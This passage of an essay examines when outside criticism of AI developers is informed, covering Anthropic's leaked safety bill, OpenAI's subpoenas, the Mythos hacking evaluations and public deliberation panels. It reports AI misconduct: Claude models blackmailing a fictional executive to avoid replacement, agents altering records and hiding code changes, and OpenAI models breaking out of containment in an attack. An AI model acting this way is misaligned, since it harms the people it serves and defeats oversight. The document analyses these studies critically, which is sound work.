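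Google said that it was keeping its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had been through rigorous checks. The Seoul pledge set no deadline for publishing reports, so it was arguable whether Google had breached it. But a report that comes out after the public has been using a model for weeks does little to help people decide whether to trust the model.

The parliamentarians' letter couldn't speed up the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, which had been out for four months. When Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November, it published a model card the same day. But it had already done this for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, four weeks before the letter. Google had also agreed that summer to sign the EU's code of practice, and California was about to pass SB 53, which had its own reporting requirements. Any of these could explain the prompt report in November. The letter may have helped,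 but it isn't needed to explain anything Google is known to have done.

### A resignation at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks recruitment is one of the strongest pressures on a developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that he sometimes sees the same effect with customers and the media. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, since it presents Anthropic's success as good for everyone's safety, but it is consistent with Wiblin's point about talent.

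Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on September 8, 2026, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times report republished by the Irish Times, staff at several companies reacted in group chats and at private dinners, and some pressed their executives for a pause. Others began to speak publicly, including Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

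Altman told his staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday, four days after the resignation, Amodei published the first part of his essay, calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. The pledges to let in embedded assessors date from the same few days.

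Coxon's resignation may not have caused all the changes that followed it. He said that the Hugging Face attack in July had increased his fears, and the attack had also worried other researchers and led staff at three companies to meet to discuss what to do. If the attack was pushing both Coxon and the executives towards caution, some of what followed his resignation would have happened anyway. Others were already asking for the same thing. A letter of September 4 on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the developers to negotiate a common framework for pacing their work, with independent checks. Amodei's essay was 3,800 words long, so he may have been working on it before that Tuesday.

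Coxon's warning was already familiar to people in the field, so he probably added more publicity than information. One Anthropic employee wrote that he had taken "the group chat public", which seems about right. An employee who privately wants to slow down may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would call her an alarmist. Once dozens of them have said the same thing in public, she has much less to fear, and an executive can no longer treat her as an exception.

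The clearest later change was at Anthropic. For its next frontier model, the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reproduces Amodei's statement that the delay would last at least six weeks and was meant to improve the model's security and alignment. He said no security incident had caused it, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

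Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days between finishing a frontier model and using it for research on better ones. Amodei wants a law requiring all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. Anthropic is outsiders' only source for when it originally meant to start training.

Neither company stopped releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, as the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, and both Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to slow their work rather than halt it. The same report says that Anthropic had gone public that month and that its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Whatever the reason for the rise, investors don't seem to have punished the company for taking longer. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, thought the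 plan did far too little.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed it was circulating the draft, and that a spokesperson said the bill would let the government block dangerous uses of the most powerful models. The bill would also require developers to test those models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security.

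Critics looked at how hard the power to block a model would be to use. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, writes that the danger would have to be imminent and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the judge would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked. Wiblin adds that an order would expire after 45 days, and that the government would then have to prove its case again.

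The draft would also override, or preempt, state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, including much of SB 53. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had said that Congress should not do this without a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposals. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them, and was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Wiblin noticed that the clause about suspending models wasn't connected to the section that overrode state law, so the leaked text would have left the states with that power, apparently by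 mistake.

In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi condemned the draft while admitting that he was at a conference and hadn't had time to read it. He relied on people who had, including Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom he quoted. Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" and praised its rules on auditors' access to information, though he too thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall. He suggested that a company might sensibly limit emergency powers if it expected a hostile president to abuse them. Anthropic had some reason to fear this, since the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

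Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within three days of the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes him at length. Cimino said that the company had taken its damage thresholds from California law, and that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He also said that the draft went further than earlier proposals by letting a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, which thezvi granted was a big improvement.

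Another of thezvi's objections was that the Hugging Face attack would not have triggered any of the bill's provisions, since it killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. That appears correct for the provisions on blocking a model. But Cimino said the draft required developers to report when a model broke out of containment and got into outside systems. If so, the developer would at least have had to report the attack.

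Cimino called the wording on state law "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. States would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer is able to shut a model down. He was willing to reconsider the thresholds and looking for ways to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. He didn't offer to let states halt a model themselves, which was what Wiblin most wanted.

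Six weeks later, Anthropic's position had gone well beyond that. In the second part of his essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposed that federal law set a minimum that states could exceed. Public agencies or licensed outsiders would run the mandatory tests, and the government could block both training and release when a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

By the time Amodei endorsed a federal minimum, the leading House bill was already going to contain one, so the critics can't claim all the credit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, and that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new majority was expected to be much more willing to regulate, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles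 for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). On November 19 Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, announced that she would rewrite the bill so that it would not override stronger state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Cimino's promise is better evidence of the critics' influence because it came before the election and answered their objections one by one. Even so, part of what they won was a return to what Anthropic had said in June. Without the leaked draft, the critics would have had nothing to compare with that earlier statement.

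### When the company pushes back

Critics can also face legal pressure. In August 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several groups that had campaigned against it, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was challenging its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Encode had been working on SB 53, which was before California's legislature at the time. Mint reported that Calvin described his own subpoena publicly that October and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to suggest that Musk was behind all of them. He said Encode had taken no money from Musk.

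Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that someone had come to his door in Oklahoma with a demand for documents about OpenAI's governance and investors. He said the demand amounted to a request for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He also said he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had asked only whether Musk was funding him, suggesting that Musk was not.

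Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with others who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI, and he posted an excerpt from the subpoena to show what it had asked for. His question had some basis, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. But a court can find out who pays a group without learning which reporters it talks to. If Johnston described the demand correctly, it went far beyond Kwon's stated question and gave employees good reason not to contact the Midas Project.

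Some objections came from people who knew OpenAI well. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that saying so might put his career at risk. Helen Toner, a former board member, accused the company of dishonesty and intimidation in its policy work.

The subpoenas didn't silence Calvin or Johnston, who were both criticising OpenAI again in 2026. But if a smaller group read about Johnston's subpoena and decided to campaign on something else, there would be no public record of it.

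### How remarkable is the record?

Wiblin is right that some of these changes were quick and took critics little effort, but most also seem to have required little sacrifice from the developers. OpenAI withdrew a model that it could replace overnight and gave up a clause that it could hardly defend in public. Anthropic promised to reword a bill that Congress hadn't passed. The delay in training is the only response here that clearly lost a developer valuable time on a frontier model, and it followed an attack by OpenAI's models as well as a campaign by Anthropic's staff.

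The GPT‑4o case is also the only one in which outsiders' complaints plainly led a developer to change how it decides whether a model is fit to release. Those complaints concerned behaviour that any user could see. Critics did not persuade a company in any of these cases that it had underestimated a model's ability to hack or to help build a weapon. When they have disputed something closer to that, as the Midas Project did over GPT‑5.3‑Codex, the company has kept to its own view.

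Picking well-known cases exaggerates the effect of criticism, for the same reason that Beierle's published cases may overstate the benefits of public involvement. If campaigners made 100 demands of AI developers in a year, the companies might meet 12, including eight they would have met anyway because of new laws or existing plans. A list of the year's victories would have 12 entries, although the campaigners had caused only four changes and 88 demands had failed. Four changes might still be a remarkable result if three people had done all the work, and Wiblin's claim is about results relative to effort. Testing it requires counting the effort and the failures too. OpenAI's removal of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework would count among the failures, since the critics who objected never got it restored.

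The same method misses some cases where pressure worked. A manager who deletes a harsh contract clause because it might end up in a newspaper doesn't announce it, and neither does one who delays a release until the safety report is ready. Fear of criticism may do more good than criticism itself, but only people inside the companies could say how often it changes a decision.

Watchdogs could make their record easier to judge. At the start of a year, a group could publish one list of the changes it plans to ask each developer for and another of similar changes it wants but won't campaign for. A year later, someone outside the group could check both lists. If each list had 100 changes, and the companies had made 12 from the first and eight from the second, the campaign would probably deserve credit for about four.

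## When does outside criticism turn into uninformed second-guessing?

Criticism becomes uninformed second-guessing when it rests on a mistake about what the developer did, knew or claimed, and the critic could have found the mistake by checking. Getting developers to make four changes is a good result only if the original decisions were wrong, because outsiders can also push a company into a worse decision.

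### Misreading a test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, describes a now-famous experiment. A model plays Alex, an agent that reads and sends email for a fictional company and has instructions to serve American interests. The emails show that Kyle, an executive, will replace Alex that afternoon with a model that has the opposite aims, and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, and several models from other developers did so in about 80 or more.

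To get this result, the testers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also ruled out honest alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that Alex couldn't reach the board in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. When the testers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflicting goal, none of the 16 models they tried resorted to blackmail.

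The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and other misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". But the 96% came from repeated runs of one scenario, and small changes to that scenario could make a large difference. When the model faced replacement but had no conflicting goal, the blackmail rate fell from 96% to 86% for Claude Opus 4 and from 65% to 1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

VentureBeat's statement that the models "deliberately chose harmful actions" was close to Anthropic's own wording. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had set up the tests to force the model's choice, and Willison quoted the company's admission that it had left the models no other way to achieve their goals. That admission was in the main text, where readers could find it without technical training.

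The experiment can't show how often models blackmail people in actual use, because that also depends on how often they end up in Alex's position. If they did in one session in a million, a 96% blackmail rate would mean roughly one attempt per million sessions. A company running 50 million sessions a week would still have about 48 attempts a week.

### When specialists object to the same test

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises research on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't share. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analysed his own chimpanzee's signing and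 found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising.

Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of scheming also rely too much on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, don't say clearly what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had human intentions. They give the example of GPT‑4, which reportedly tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker and deceive him into solving a CAPTCHA. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model.

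"Lessons from a Chimp" argues that the model called Alex in Anthropic's blackmail study may have been playing a part, as an actor plays a gangster, in a story that left it only one way to reach its goal. The paper is right that such a study is weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people outside the story. But it also says that Anthropic admitted in supplementary material that it had closed off the alternatives, when the main post explains this. The blackmail study also had a clear control condition, which the paper found missing from many other studies.

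Anthropic's results make it less likely that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle only because it had recognised a test. In 500 further runs, the testers told the model to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This isn't proof, because the model itself sorted the runs into groups, and what it writes may not reflect how it decides.

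Summerfield and colleagues also expect that some researchers may object that scheming is dangerous enough to justify counting any kind of data as evidence for it. They answer that the stakes shouldn't affect how anyone reads the evidence. Hempel would have agreed, but Rudner's argument still applies to deciding when to take precautions.

They also argue that a model capable of harm is less worrying if it has no inclination to cause it, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. But when Anthropic's testers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, it still blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs. The testers had also told it to serve American interests, so it may have been obeying one order at the expense of the other, but agents in real companies will get conflicting orders too.

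### Judging a decision by what happened next

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it ended. Those people thought that outcome had been more likely from the start than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Critics of a developer can make the same mistake after a release turns out well or badly.

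OpenAI held back GPT‑2 in 2019 because it feared disinformation and spam. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article about a model that Anthropic held back in April 2026, notes that people then welcomed GPT‑3 and got used to the faults of later models. But OpenAI couldn't have known in 2019 that this would happen. Also, small risks usually end without harm, even when they weren't worth taking.

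Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions a similar argument, that OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 matched Anthropic's model on many hacking tests and no catastrophe followed its launch. But Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the version with fewer guardrails to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened without those restrictions.

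Bad outcomes also mislead people. California's attorney general calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", but anyone reading OpenAI's records today can spot the relevant warnings more easily than staff could at the time, when those warnings were mixed with others about things that never happened. He would have a stronger case if he could show that OpenAI's staff knew about the models' earlier message boards before the attack. A court could then ask what a careful company would have done about them.

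### Alarm that feeds on itself

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, describes how public alarm can grow without new evidence. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind, and each person who talks about it makes it easier for others to recall. Some join in because they assume so many worried people must know something, and others because they don't want to look callous.

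In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's new model to a well-known graph of how long a software task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails half the time. METR put the figure at 16 hours or more, and social media filled with alarmed posts. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the graph covered only software tasks and that a model that fails half the time isn't reliable. Requiring 80% success gave much shorter times. He also dismissed a forecaster's worry that the model had "broken" the graph, though METR had said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

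Thousands of people sharing the same graph add no more evidence than the copyists who signed the letter about Heron. Some may also have reasons to spread more alarm than they feel. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American, in *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, that security officers and vendors have a rational incentive to stress the worst consequences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said organisations rarely lose money by predicting calamity.

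A cascade can also spread a justified worry, as may have happened among AI developers' staff after Jacob Coxon resigned. The useful question is whether anyone joining in has seen something the people before them hadn't.

### False balance

During the MMR scare, reporters gave two sides equal space when the evidence overwhelmingly favoured one. Coverage of Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, risked a different distortion. Mashable described AI boosters who thought the model proved that human-level AI was close and sceptics who called the announcement a publicity stunt, then asked experts who was right.

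The specialists interviewed by Scientific American belonged to neither camp. Swire said that many cybersecurity professors thought Mythos was "pretty much what was expected", while Martin called it "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Neither denied that Mythos was a significant advance. A reader who heard only the loudest people on each side would have missed this agreement and might have concluded that nobody knew whether the model could hack at all.

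Giving both sides equal space makes sense when specialists are evenly divided. It also makes sense when people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, since a majority of engineers can't settle that for everyone else.

### Critics with something to sell

AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find flaws in software, claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show what Mythos could do. AISLE has an obvious interest in persuading customers that they don't need Mythos, but its claim is still worth checking, because anyone can run the small models. The claim's significance depends on how much help the models had, since recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

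A rival can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a rival runs 20 tests on Heron and publishes only the three that Heron failed. Even if those three results are accurate, a reader who knows about the conflict of interest should ask for the other 17.

Developers also choose which results to publicise. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reading the documents released with a model as advertising aimed mainly at customers and investors. That is sensible for the examples in a company's announcement, but it goes too far for system cards, which sometimes contain damaging admissions, as the one for GPT‑5.3‑Codex did.

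### When users want the old model back

When OpenAI launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT‑4o, whose flattery had caused trouble that spring. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. VentureBeat reports that they valued the model's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours and restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) said that some of these customers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT‑4o's warmth.

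In that statement, on January 29, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that its newer models now offered the warmth and choice of style that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the protest movement accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build replacements. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, though software developers could still use the model.

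OpenAI didn't give safety as a reason for the 2026 retirement, so the protesters weren't fighting a safety decision. But their protests the previous August had kept in use a model known for its "people-pleasing communication style", in the words of The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT‑4o because it encouraged delusions in a few users, the protest might have looked much the same. People who love a model know what they are losing and can easily find one another, while people it has harmed may not realise it, or may be asking for it back. A company that only counted complaints would therefore hear far more from users who love the model than from users it has harmed.

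The protesters also had complaints that needed no technical knowledge. They said OpenAI had promised plenty of notice, but it gave 15 days. The 0.1% figure may also have understated GPT‑4o's popularity, because free users couldn't choose it. If 5% of users were paying customers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. But neither percentage shows whether GPT‑4o was good for the people who chose it.

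### Did Anthropic withhold Mythos for publicity?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. The company gave access to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Trent argued in *Anthropic's Mythos* that the announcement was hype to promote the company's products.

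People who agreed with Trent could have meant that Mythos was less capable than Anthropic said, that it was merely the next step in an existing trend, or that Anthropic withheld it to attract attention. Evidence against one of these claims may not affect the others.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provided the best early evidence about the model's ability. Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

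These networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute said it couldn't tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. Martin compared Mythos to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Mythos had also failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial plant. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version finished the plant simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six.

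Some coverage misreported these results in a way that helped the sceptics. Quinn wrote that Mythos was powerful on isolated tasks but struggled more with complex attack chains. The institute had reported "continued improvement" on isolated tasks and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks, so its evidence for a large advance was stronger for the kind of attack Quinn said Mythos struggled with.

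Marcus argued that Mythos was close to the existing trend, citing a chart based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of general ability. Epoch AI then built a similar index from about fifteen hacking tests. On the hacking index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT‑5.5 was about three months ahead. Marcus may still be right about general ability, because a model can be far ahead at hacking and still be close to the trend overall.

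Epoch AI also explains why some people thought Mythos was no better than GPT‑5.5. Many of them had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos, which was about as good as GPT‑5.5. Others relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum, and harder tests later showed a difference between them.

Most of those tests measured how well a model exploits a flaw that has already been found. The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so organisations may have found more flaws simply because they were searching much harder.

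Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its main advantages over them may be fewer false alarms and more accurate severity ratings.

Later tests largely resolved the doubt about exploiting flaws, but the doubts about finding them and about well-defended targets remained reasonable. It is also unclear whether Mythos began a faster trend. The institute had already shortened its estimate of the doubling time of AI hacking abilities from eight months to 4.7 before Mythos and GPT‑5.5 beat that pace too. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this might have been a single jump.

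Hacking tests can't show why Anthropic withheld the model. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which *Behold Mythos!* describes as identical to the new Claude Mythos 5 except for restrictions on subjects such as security and biology. A company that had been waiting for safeguards would do this, but so might one that wanted two months of publicity before a launch. Anthropic could also have had both motives, since a cautious decision can be good advertising. Internal messages from before April 7 might reveal its motives, but they have little bearing on whether the decision was right.

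In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) called the decision a reminder that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives. None of the results above affects this objection, which would hold just as well if Mythos were exactly as dangerous as Anthropic said.

### How often would a good critic be right?

Even a good critic will often be wrong if most of the decisions she examines are sound. Suppose developers make 1,000 safety decisions, and 50 of them are unsound. A critic objects to 70% of the unsound decisions and 10% of the sound ones. She makes 35 correct complaints and 95 mistaken ones, so about 27% of her complaints are right.

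Her complaints are still useful, because each one raises the chance that a decision is unsound from 5% to 27%. Suppose checking a complaint takes two days and costs $100,000, and delaying a release for a month costs $10 million. Checking all 130 complaints would cost $13 million. If the checks are accurate, the company would then delay only the 35 releases with a real problem, which would cost $350 million. Delaying all 130 releases without checking would cost $1.3 billion, including $950 million for releases with nothing wrong. If a release could do irreversible harm within two days, the company should hold it until the check is done.

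Avoiding mistaken complaints would make the critic's complaints more reliable than catching every unsound decision would. If she caught all 50 unsound decisions but still objected to 95 sound ones, 34% of her complaints would be right. If she caught only 35 but objected to just 19 sound ones, 65% would be right. Her complaints would also be right more often at a developer that made more unsound decisions. With her original error rates, she would be right 64% of the time at a company where 20% of decisions were unsound.

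Nobody has figures like these for real critics, partly because people disagree about which decisions were unsound. A critic's silence also shouldn't reassure a company much. In the first example, the critic raised no objection to 870 decisions, and 15 of those were unsound.

### Questions to ask about a criticism

Anyone deciding whether to check a complaint can start by identifying the claim it disputes. For example, "Anthropic hyped Mythos" is too vague to check until the critic says whether they mean its hacking ability, the trend or the company's motives.

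The critic's evidence also matters. Curl's maintainer had seen what Mythos found in his own code, whereas most people sharing METR's graph had seen only the graph. Evidence that appeared after the decision may show that the developer was wrong without showing that the developer was careless.

A serious critic should be able to say what would answer the complaint. For example, a single record might show whether OpenAI had assigned the risk tiers that the Midas Project couldn't find. Marcus also made a claim that could be proved wrong when he predicted that Mythos would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how much paid online work an AI system can do. But no developer could satisfy a critic who treats every cautious decision as publicity and every release as recklessness.

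The last sign is how the critic responds to an answer. Once Epoch AI had explained that some comparisons used the earlier version of Mythos, a fair critic would drop those comparisons or explain why they still mattered. Tyler Johnston was similarly fair about the wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

Developers should have to answer the same questions, because they can use a critic's ignorance as an excuse to dismiss a sound objection. Hatheway notes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. If no one else could object, developers would mostly be judging themselves.

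Suppose a campaigner writes that Claude blackmails people in 96% of scenarios, and that companies therefore can't rely on written instructions to control their AI agents. Her number is wrong, but Anthropic's own experiment supports her conclusion. Instructions didn't reliably stop the blackmail, and they reduced corporate espionage only from 96% to 75%. If Anthropic just corrected the number and called her uninformed, it would leave her conclusion unanswered. A better reply would also tell her that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, although its researchers have also found agents altering records and hiding changes to code in other simulations.

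## Do organised public panels judge better than open criticism?

The campaigner who misquoted the blackmail figure was a self-appointed critic, like most people who complain about AI developers. Such complaints may be right, but they don't show what everyone else would think after studying the matter. The organisers of a mini-public try to find that out by choosing a group of citizens, usually by lot, to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

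### From the draw to the recommendations

Suppose California sets up a mini-public on how much risk people should have to bear from models like Heron. Its organisers write to 20,000 random addresses, and 800 people volunteer. They then draw 100 of the volunteers by lot, so that the group matches the state by age, sex, education and region. The second draw can't correct for every difference between volunteers and other residents. People who already worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer, and so are people with free weekends, which is one reason organisers often pay members for their time.

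Over several weekends, the members read a briefing and question specialists who disagree with one another. Facilitators lead small-group discussions and try to stop confident speakers from dominating. The members then draft recommendations and vote on them. The Cambridge board did much the same, except that the city manager picked its members.

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members and was chaired by a judge, spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 considering the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Of the members who voted, 64% said abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reason. In the referendum that followed, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The two questions weren't identical, but the assembly's view was close to the wider public's on a matter that no expert could have settled.

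James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed a version called the Deliberative Poll. Several hundred people answer the same survey before and after a few days of briefings and discussion, and they don't have to agree on anything. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas held eight of these polls on how to meet future demand. The average share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Fishkin and his colleagues have generally found that participants know more afterwards, and that the people who learn most tend to change their minds most.

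A change of mind isn't always an improvement, though. Sunstein and two colleagues had Colorado residents discuss climate change and other political questions in groups drawn entirely from liberal Boulder or entirely from conservative Colorado Springs. Most groups held more extreme views afterwards. Fishkin's design uses mixed groups, balanced briefings and moderators to guard against this, so its results are weak evidence about discussions that lack them.

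### What a poll misses

An opinion poll is cheaper than a panel and reaches people who would never give up a weekend to attend one. But it counts answers from people who have never thought about the question. In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third offered an opinion.

Polls on AI are more useful for measuring public mood than for making a particular decision. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. These results are a good reason for a developer to take public unease seriously, but they don't show whether it should sell Heron only to vetted customers.

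People's answers can change during an organised discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on a forum that Meta held in November 2025, where 319 Americans discussed glasses with a built-in AI assistant. An advisory committee checked the briefing, software moderated the small-group video discussions, and experts answered the groups' questions. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 54.7% before the discussions to 72.7% afterwards.

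Few of the new opponents seem to have been former supporters. Support fell by only 2.2 points, from 18.2% to 16%, while the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell by 9.4 points and the share in the middle fell by 6.4. These are net changes, so some people may have moved the other way, but the discussions apparently did more to help undecided people form an opinion than to change existing opinions.

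Deliberation has also made people keener on AI. In all ten national samples from forums between 2023 and 2025, more participants said after the forum than before it that AI had a positive effect on their lives. The increase ranged from 1.1 points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. Participants may have learned about useful applications they hadn't heard of, or warmed to AI because they enjoyed an event arranged by an AI company. A control group can show that the forum changed people's minds, but not which explanation is right.

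American participants in these forums were also less positive in 2025 than in 2023. Before any discussion, 49.8% saw positive effects in 2023, compared with 38.2% in 2025. Even after deliberating, only 47.2% of the 2025 group did, which was still below the 2023 starting figure. The comparison is rough because the forums covered different products, but a panel's verdict on AI can go out of date within two years.

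### Writing rules for Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, that tried to let the public write one. The project recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. It excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot that included them had produced poor data.

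Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but they heard no expert evidence and held no discussions, so the exercise was closer to an unusually open poll than to a mini-public. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start with. They also removed duplicates, insults and anything they thought training couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements.

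To choose among these statements, the researchers grouped participants who tended to vote alike, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probability of agreement in one group by that in the other.

Suppose one group has two-thirds of the participants. If 95% of that group and 40% of the other agree with a statement, about 77% of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would have been included.

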